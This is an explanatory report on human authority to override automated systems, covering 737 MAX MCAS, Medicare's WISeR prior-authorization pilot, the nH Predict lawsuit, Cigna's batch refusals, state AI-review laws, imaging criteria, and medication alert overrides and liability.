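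Aircraft designers divide authority between pilot and computer differently in flight envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, the computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding certain limits, however hard the pilot pulls on the sidestick, though some failures disable these protections. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

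Airbus's approach helps a frightened pilot who would otherwise stall the aircraft while trying to avoid the ground, whereas Boeing's helps a pilot who needs to go past the limit or whose computer has bad data. In November 2014, sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze during the climb out of Bilbao. The protection system wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew could still disable this hard limit, but they had to work out how. They did it by switching off part of the equipment that supplied the data, and they recovered fully.

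Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could also override its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), but Boeing had not told them about it and the manuals didn't describe it. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In its original form, it relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail surface.

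On 28 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the stabilizer trim cutout switches and landed safely. The next day the same fault occurred on the same aircraft with a different crew. They did not use the switches, and all 189 people on board died. Both crews had the power to override MCAS, but to use it the second crew had to recognise, among several alarms, a fault in a system they had never heard of.

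Knowing about MCAS was not enough either, because an override has to work under the conditions in which people will need it. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches in March 2019. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface by hand. They appear to have restored the power, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. Boeing later changed the system to compare two sensors, to activate only once per event, and never to push harder than pilots could counter with the control column.

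### When a near-binding instruction is justified

The most obvious argument for making pilots obey TCAS is lack of time. A crew cannot stop to consult a superior, and nobody can undo a collision. Payment decisions are much slower, as the waits for Australian aged care show. Some patients need treatment within hours, but an institution can pay provisionally and correct the decision later. Urgency may justify applying a default result until somebody reviews the case, but it doesn't justify forbidding that person to change the result.

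Coordination is a stronger argument for obedience, but it hardly applies to payment. An assessor who raises one man's care level does not make someone else's correct level dangerous. A generous assessor does strain the budget, but only over many cases, so managers have time to respond. In lending, differences between decision-makers can even help creditworthy applicants.

When institutions appeal to coordination, they may mean consistency. Treating similar people alike is a good reason to limit discretion, but one inconsistent decision does not make the others fail. Pilots also share the danger of a bad override, whereas an assessor who wrongly changes a result usually suffers far less than the patient or the taxpayer. This is a reason to review assessors' overrides more closely, and perhaps to limit them more tightly, but the review can happen after the change.

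TCAS also has a narrow task. It needs little more than the positions and movements of nearby aircraft. Its designers know most of what it leaves out, such as terrain and the risk of a stall, so the rules can give warnings about those priority over TCAS. Nobody could write a similar list for an older person's life, where a wife's coming hospital stay is one of thousands of facts that might be missing. A crew that follows an unnecessary "level off" also usually loses little, while someone given too low a care level may go without help for months.

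TCAS's performance is better documented than that of most payment models, though less fully than one might expect for a system that pilots must nearly always obey. Radar and flight recorders show how far apart aircraft passed, and monitoring of one version of the software led to improvements in the next. But the EUROCONTROL study includes only a handful of close encounters in which pilots followed the RA, so the case for obedience also depends heavily on simulations. Among payment and approval models, credit scoring comes closest to having such evidence, since lenders can see which approved borrowers default, yet FHA still lets an underwriter approve a loan that its scorecard refers. Australia's aged care tool has no comparable record, but its assessors have less freedom to change a funding level than a pilot has to refuse an RA.

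## Who can overrule the model when a health insurer uses it to decide on payment?

A doctor can usually give a treatment even if an insurer's model counts against it, but cannot make the insurer pay. Only a reviewer who works for the insurer, or for a company the insurer has hired, can override the model. The treating doctor can correct the inputs by sending that reviewer better records, or escalate by asking for a conversation or appealing a refusal.

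Insurers mostly use these models in prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance and the insurer may refuse to pay if it hasn't. In the United States, Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The government pays the bills in original Medicare, while private insurers run Medicare Advantage with government money. Private insurers have long relied on prior authorization, but original Medicare rarely used it until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

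### One request, from submission to appeal

WISeR covers 41 types of service that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The most common is an epidural steroid injection for back pain. In each state, one technology company, the contractor, reviews the requests.

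Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give such an injection to a 74-year-old woman. The doctor can ask the contractor for approval, or give the injection first and then bill Medicare. Without prior approval, Medicare's regional claims processor, a private insurer, suspends the claim and sends it to the contractor for review, and the doctor has 45 days to supply the records, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

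If the doctor asks first, the contractor compares the woman's records with Medicare's published coverage criteria. In its request for applications, CMS allowed software to approve a request without human review, but required a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, officially a "non-affirmation". That clinician can overrule software that points towards refusal, but must apply the coverage criteria and so has little freedom to help a patient who does not meet them. The clinician's task is to "confirm" that the request fails the criteria, which suggests that the software's result often comes first. Automation bias could then make the clinician agree with it too readily.

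CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the woman's life, health or recovery. An approval lasts 120 days. A refusal must include a detailed explanation, and the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, perhaps with a missing scan or notes from a physiotherapist. With a resubmission, the doctor can also ask for a peer-to-peer call with one of the contractor's clinicians who knows the specialty. The doctor can argue the case on the call, but the contractor's clinician makes the decision and must do so within 24 hours.

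A doctor may find it hard to learn who made the first decision. One webinar participant asked Virtix Health, Washington's contractor, to prove that a physician had taken part in a denial by giving the physician's name, specialty and time of review. In *WISeR in Practice*, the company answers that doctors may ask its physicians about their background during the live call, so a doctor who has no time for a call doesn't get that proof.

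If the contractor still refuses, the doctor may give the injection anyway after warning the woman in writing that Medicare is unlikely to pay. The claims processor must then deny the claim. It cannot override the contractor's decision either, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

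The doctor and patient can appeal only after a claim is denied. The claims processor hears the first appeal, and later ones can go to an independent contractor, an administrative law judge, an appeals council and a federal court. A woman who goes without the injection because she cannot risk paying for it herself has no denied claim, so she cannot appeal.

One engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees, not the contractors, make the final decisions, but this conflicts with the process CMS has published.

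### How a refusal earns money

Contractors earn nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays them

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the average amount Medicare spends in the area when a patient has the treatment. The discount d is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the contractor can't take credit for those savings. The 0.25 is the contractor's share. The factor q depends on the contractor's quality score and is 1 for a score of 85% or more, 0.95 for 60% to 84%, and 0.9 for anything lower.

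If B is $1,000 and d is 4%, a contractor with a good score earns $240 for a refusal, while one with the worst possible score earns $216, only $24 less. The score reflects the accuracy and speed of decisions, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or expel a contractor, and these threats are probably a stronger deterrent than the score.

The formula has a better safeguard against wrongful refusals. A contractor loses the whole $240 if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal, and CMS takes the money back if it has already paid. The contractor also pays to handle every resubmission. CMS argues that this rewards getting the first decision right. But the safeguard works only when someone contests the refusal. If the doctor gives up, the contractor generally keeps the money whether or not the woman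 qualified for the injection.

### The first year's results

Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with trends elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected and used the other targeted services in the study nearly 20% less than expected. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed.

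Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, points out that the use of services outside the programme did not change significantly. That makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The records also include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger than these figures suggest.

Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it probably disappeared because doctors stopped asking for it. If any of that care was necessary, reviewers and appeal bodies can't correct the mistake because they never see the case.

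Approval figures are less complete. A Washington Post analysis found that the Texas contractor approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports these figures from a legal complaint against CMS. If both Texas figures cover the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed, or more than half. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is less useful, because CMS chose services for WISeR where it suspected waste.

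The complaint came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the programme. Citing those records, EFF reports that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate can result from bad decisions, bad requests or incomplete paperwork, and the totals don't distinguish between these causes.

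The same records show that CMS soon had trouble with its contractors. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's had sent no decision letters, and Ohio's had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS also questioned Virtix's pattern of denials. The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems.

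In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". CMS postponed two of the trial's services in April, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

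### Why payers want the final say

Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so a doctor who recommends an expensive procedure often profits from it. If the treating doctor could override any refusal, a dishonest doctor would override all of them. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* mentions providers who bill Medicare for costly skin substitutes or implanted nerve stimulators that may not help the patient. An unnecessary operation wastes money and can cause pain, bleeding or infection.

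Review before treatment also helps honest doctors, since they know in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly. CMS hopes software will approve most requests quickly. The criteria are public, and CMS says it excluded from review emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

These are good reasons to have someone other than the treating doctor check expensive elective care, but they don't justify paying the reviewer's employer only for refusals. Medicare already pays its ordinary claims processors for the cost of a review, whatever the result. Some critics also found the timing odd. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, notes that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization. CMS replies that WISeR targets a few services prone to abuse, while the pledge concerns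 reviews that have become unnecessary.

WISeR returns some authority to doctors with a good record. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period, and has at least 90% of them approved, can skip prior authorization and review before payment. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the contractor may request records for no more than ten claims. Exemptions were due to begin in July 2026. An exemption is better for these doctors than an override because they don't have to contest decisions case by case. But a doctor who treats unusual patients may never reach 90%, even if every request is medically sound.

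### Congress and the courts

GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress as a rule before it took effect. It rejected the argument by CMS's parent department that the notice was only guidance and that WISeR was voluntary. GAO found that participation by doctors and other providers was "largely involuntary", because they could choose only between review before treatment and review before payment. It also found that the notice effectively moved decisions from the claims processors to companies with a different way of working and a different financial interest.

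GAO's decision helped WISeR's opponents in Congress use a special procedure for overturning agency rules. In July the Senate rejected their attempt by 46 votes to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The decision did not stop the programme, and GAO did not decide whether WISeR denies necessary care.

Some Republicans also opposed the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had voted to block it, according to *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The committee's spending bill stalled, and a temporary spending law left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot years before its planned finish in 2031.

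EFF sued in March 2026 because CMS had allegedly failed to answer its request for records, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. The suit doesn't ask a court to stop WISeR, but it has produced much of the public evidence about how the contractors performed.

### What Medicare Advantage insurers must do

Private Medicare Advantage insurers face more explicit rules on individual assessment. Since January 2024, a CMS regulation has required them to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. They generally can't apply stricter criteria of their own to refuse care that original Medicare would cover. A physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it.

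CMS clarified in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but not one that bases the decision on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances. For example, software may predict how long someone will need to stay in a nursing home, but the insurer can't end payment based on that prediction alone and must first check the patient's actual condition.

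These rules require the insurer's reviewer to look beyond the model, but they don't set a minimum time for the review or require the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the model's answer. A reviewer who glances at the notes and accepts the prediction may be hard to tell apart from one who considered the case properly. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation but doesn't have to follow it.

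If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient can ask it to reconsider. Someone who didn't take part in the first decision must handle that appeal, and if the dispute is about medical necessity, that person must be a physician. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. Patients whose nursing home coverage is about to end can use a faster appeal to an outside organisation.

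### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about such predictions involves UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid for about a year until he died.

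The families allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction in place of doctors' judgment, told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. On a stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If this is true, employees could formally override the prediction but could hardly ever do so without risking discipline or dismissal.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that the company bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

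In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court could examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. The court made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the model. The surviving claims then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

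*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process during those years, but the figures don't show why refusals rose. Changes in policy or in the mix of requests could also have contributed.

The complaint's most repeated claim, that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, is based on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. Only a tiny proportion of patients appealed, so the figure is weak evidence of the model's overall error rate.

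### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

Critics of automated refusals often cite the claim that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which comes from the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). The reporters obtained internal company documents showing that the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending about 100 hours in total.

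The average reflects claims refused in batches, not a doctor looking at each file for a second. The system, PXDX, compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When they didn't match, it put the claim in a batch for a doctor to refuse. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 refusals without opening any patient's file.

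Cigna said the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services and doesn't stop anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment. The patient may still get the bill. Cigna also denies that PXDX uses AI, and a list of matching codes is much simpler than most things people call AI. But if the doctor didn't read the file, the signature added nothing to the list's result. A rule that only requires a doctor to sign each refusal would not have prevented this.

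### How many refusals do appeals correct?

KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. Insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

Multiplying the last two figures gives the share of all refusals that appeals corrected:

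0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

So appeals changed about 9 in every 100 refusals, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

As with the reviews of Australian care levels, people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the high reversal rate doesn't mean four in five of those 3.6 million were wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor adds a document the insurer didn't have the first time. In those cases the patient needed the care, but the first reviewer may have judged the original file correctly.

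The appeal figures alone barely constrain the error rate. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, to 97.8%, if all of them were.

A random sample can narrow this range because it includes refusals that nobody contested. In 2022, the health department's inspector general published a review of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had made during one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample predates the current rules and most of the current software, but 13% is probably a better guide to the error rate than 80.7%. If the same rate applied to the refusals of 2024, insurers wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

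### Three state laws on the human reviewer

Several states now regulate how insurers use AI to refuse care. The laws of California, Texas and Arizona all require a person to make the final decision to refuse, but they set different requirements for the reviewer.

| Law | Limit on software | What the human reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (in force since January 2025) | It may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely solely on group data | A physician or other competent licensed professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
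| Texas, SB 815 (since September 2025) | It may not make a refusal, "wholly or partly" | Under older Texas law, a physician must offer to discuss the case with the treating doctor before refusing |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (since July 2026) | None specific to AI | The insurer's medical director must review each medical-necessity refusal individually and use independent medical judgment |

Texas has the strictest wording about software, but what it prohibits depends largely on what "partly" means. A physician who reads an algorithm's recommendation and then refuses the request has arguably let the algorithm make part of the decision, though an insurer could answer that the physician alone made it. California avoids some of this difficulty by listing what the reviewer must consider, which an investigator can check against the file.

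Arizona's law applies even to insurers, such as Cigna, that say they do not use AI. The medical director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, so signing refusals in batches would clearly break the law. But independent judgment is hard to prove. A regulator would need to know which records the director opened, for how long, and how often the director disagreed with the software.

The older Texas rule on discussion may help the treating doctor most, because the conversation comes before a refusal. WISeR offers the conversation only after a refusal, as part of a resubmission. A doctor who explains an unusual case in time may never have to contest a decision. But none of the three laws lets the treating doctor replace the insurer's decision with their own.

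State AI laws also leave out many patients, even without a federal attempt to override them. States can't regulate original Medicare, and federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their workers' health costs themselves. A WISeR patient in Texas or Arizona must therefore rely on CMS's requirements for the contractor's reviewer, even though state law would protect a neighbour with ordinary private insurance.

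## Must a clinician follow the decision support they are required to consult?

Clinicians usually don't have to follow the decision support they are required to consult. Even where a law or hospital requires them to consult the software first, doctors can order a scan it rates as inappropriate or prescribe a drug despite a warning. But a clinician who disagrees with the software may have to spend extra time, document the disagreement and answer for the result if the patient is harmed. Doctors have much less freedom when an insurer's reviewer refuses to pay.

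### A scan that Medicare would pay for either way

In the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014, Congress tried to reduce unnecessary CT, MRI and other advanced scans. Before ordering one for a Medicare patient, a doctor would have to consult software containing appropriate use criteria, which are guidelines on when a scan suits a patient's condition. Only medical specialty societies and other organisations led by health care providers could develop or endorse the criteria.

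Suppose a doctor wants an MRI of a man's lower back. She enters his symptoms, and the software reports that the order follows the criteria, that it doesn't, or that no criteria apply. She may order the MRI in all three cases, and she passes the answer to the radiology practice that will do the scan. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Medicare can pay the practice even if the order goes against the criteria, but only if the claim names the software she consulted, includes the answer and identifies her.

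Payment therefore requires a result from the software, but not a favourable one. If the doctor doesn't consult any software, the immediate penalty falls on the radiology practice, which loses its fee. The law exempts emergencies and hospital inpatients, and lets the government exempt doctors for whom consulting the software would be a significant hardship, such as those in rural areas without good internet access.

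Doctors who often ordered against the criteria would eventually have lost some of this freedom. Each year, the government was to use two years of data to identify "outliers" with low adherence, naming no more than 5% of the professionals who order scans. From 2020, outliers would have needed prior authorization, and the reviewer would have applied the same criteria they had departed from. Looking at patterns makes sense because any single departure may be right. But as with WISeR's exemptions, a specialist with unusual patients could be at a disadvantage, and the law doesn't require the government to adjust for that. CMS never published its method for identifying outliers.

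### The trial that came first

CMS had already tried the idea in a two-year trial that began in October 2011. Its *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Evaluation Report to Congress* covers 139,757 orders by 3,916 doctors for 12 common types of scan. For the first six months, the software rated orders without showing doctors the ratings. For the next 18 months, it showed doctors each rating immediately, and they could change the order or proceed with it unchanged.

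The software could rate only 35% of the orders. It couldn't match the others to a guideline, either because none existed or because the doctor had not entered exactly the right information. Among rated orders, the share that followed the guidelines ranged from 62% to 82% across the five participating groups of practices before doctors saw the ratings, and from 75% to 84% afterwards.

RAND's *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction* (2015), a press release from the organisation that evaluated the trial, presents the increase as a success. The report to Congress is more cautious because the share of unrated orders also changed. Suppose 30 of 100 orders follow the guidelines, 10 don't and 60 are unrated, so 75% of the rated orders are appropriate. If doctors then describe five of the inappropriate orders in terms the software can't match, the figure rises to 86% (30 of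 35), although every patient gets the same scan as before.

In four of the five groups, doctors changed or cancelled only about 2% to 10% of the orders the software rated inappropriate. In the fifth, they cancelled 18%. If 35 of every 100 orders get a rating, a tenth of those are rated inappropriate, and doctors change a tenth of the inappropriate ones, the software would lead them to change about one order in 290. Doctors reported that ordering a scan took 7.2 minutes during the trial, up from 3.9 minutes before it. At that rate, they would spend nearly 16 extra hours ordering scans for each order changed.

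This estimate would miss any scans that doctors had learned not to order. But most groups showed no effect on the number of scans, and in at most two groups, scans fell by one or two per 100 patients.

The doctors had some good reasons to ignore the ratings. One group estimated that 20–30% of the guidelines conflicted with its own standards of care, and many guidelines rested on expert opinion instead of trials. The software also gave its advice after the doctor had chosen a scan, though many would have preferred help choosing one. The report warns that users might learn which entries always produce an "appropriate" rating and enter those, as an Australian assessor might adjust the answers on an aged care form.

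### Why Medicare paused the programme

The 2014 law required doctors to start consulting the software in January 2017. CMS instead began a voluntary period in July 2018 and a testing period in January 2020, and it denied no claims for missing information during the test, according to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. CMS kept extending the test and never started the penalties. On 1 January 2024 it paused the programme and withdrew the regulations.

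CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024) explains that the agency paused the program because it had "exhausted all reasonable options" for meeting the law's requirement that claims report each consultation in real time. CMS did not give the trial's poor results as its reason. The law remains in place, so CMS can't choose an easier reporting method. In March 2026, its website still gave no date for a restart.

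Some members of Congress want to remove the obstacle through the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act. Doctors would attest that they had consulted the criteria, and CMS would audit them later, according to AuntMinnie's *Bipartisan bill revives Medicare medical imaging oversight*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that a wider House bill took up the proposal in July 2026. Doctors would still have to document only that they had consulted the guidelines. Supporters cite projected Medicare savings of about $2 billion over ten years. The earlier trial gives little reason to expect that much, unless the guidelines and software have improved greatly since 2013.

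### How often doctors override medication alerts

Clinicians encounter decision support far more often when they prescribe. Hospital software checks each prescription for problems such as an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or too high a dose, and interrupts with an alert if it finds one. A clinician overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway.

Override rates are often above 90%. In the records examined by *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, clinicians overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. At two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

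Judging whether those overrides were right is harder, because someone has to read the patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, and in many of them pharmacists or doctors had read the records. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert.

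| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older people | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Some of this variation probably comes from the reviewers' standards. In two studies of intensive care units, one using data from 2016 and the other from 2016 and 2017, reviewers judged 82% of interaction alert overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they were applying the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that reviewers at another hospital would reach the same verdict.

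The type of alert also doesn't reliably indicate whether an override is right. Most studies in the review found that doctors were usually right to override allergy alerts, but at the two Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode wrongly.

Wrong overrides can be dangerous. Five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

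### When the alert is the problem

If most alerts are irrelevant, even a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override most of them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant. At that rate, such a doctor would override about 93% of alerts. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

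A high override rate can also hide serious mistakes. If doctors at the same hospital overrode 98% of alerts, they would follow only 20 in every 1,000. Even if all 20 were relevant, the doctors would override at least 53 of the 73 relevant alerts. A hospital can't tell from the override rate alone whether to retrain its doctors or rewrite its alerts.

Many alerts misfire because the software lacks or doesn't use some fact that the doctor knows. For example, the patient may have taken the same drug for years without trouble, which is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians overrode 37% of alerts warning that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers riskier. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller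 before, but only about 4% of the rest. Past use is sensible to consider, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

Other alerts interrupt at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds doctors to check the list of medicines a patient takes at home. If a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it, the alert still appears, but the doctor can do nothing useful in response.

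*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding alerts can become a habit after enough false alarms. The clinician then dismisses the rare important alert along with the others, which is the reverse of automation bias.

A hospital can make its decision support binding by removing the override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. These figures show that mandatory alerts are effective at stopping prescriptions, but not that each blocked prescription was wrong. The paper recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not take, and reminders for low-risk problems. That seems reasonable, since a mistaken block does the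 most harm when the patient needs an unusual treatment and nobody on the ward can lift the block.

### Software that a clinician can check

US law regulates decision support less strictly if the clinician can check its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and software can count as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software does not count as one if it meets four criteria:

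- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

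FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how a developer can meet the last criterion. The developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. Commercial secrecy does not excuse a developer from explaining the basis for the software's advice. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways.

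The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency's approach to urgent decisions has changed little since 2022, and the agency still hasn't said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

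As with pilots' collision warnings, if the user has no time to check the advice, someone else should check the software first.

But the FDA's test concerns what the software is meant to do, not how clinicians use it. In Medicare's imaging trial, the software linked its ratings to the guidelines behind them, but few doctors in the focus groups had looked at the guidelines, partly because they usually had to search a long document. Even if the software passes the test, a clinician gains no right against an employer, so a hospital could buy software whose reasoning is easy to review and still expect its staff to follow the advice.

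### Who takes the blame

A doctor can harm a patient by following bad advice from software or rejecting good advice. A US malpractice court usually asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. The software's advice can be evidence for either side, but following it isn't a complete defence.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not judge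 doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care less harshly than those who accepted it. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has some reason to follow the software, especially when it recommends standard care.

Disagreeing with the software can make a radiologist's missed diagnosis look worse. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). Participants read a short written case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had spotted the problem than when it had also missed it. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could change the result.

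These findings suggest that requiring consultation could make overriding riskier, even if the law allows it. Under the imaging programme, the claim would have recorded that a scan went against the criteria, and a patient's lawyer might have used that record. The reason a doctor picks from a menu when overriding can also create legal risk. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that a third of overrides carried the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended". If the doctor then forgot to monitor the patient, the recorded reason could count as evidence of carelessness.

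The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. If a doctor dismisses hundreds of useless alerts and then a vital one, both the doctor and the hospital that left the useless alerts switched on have made a mistake.

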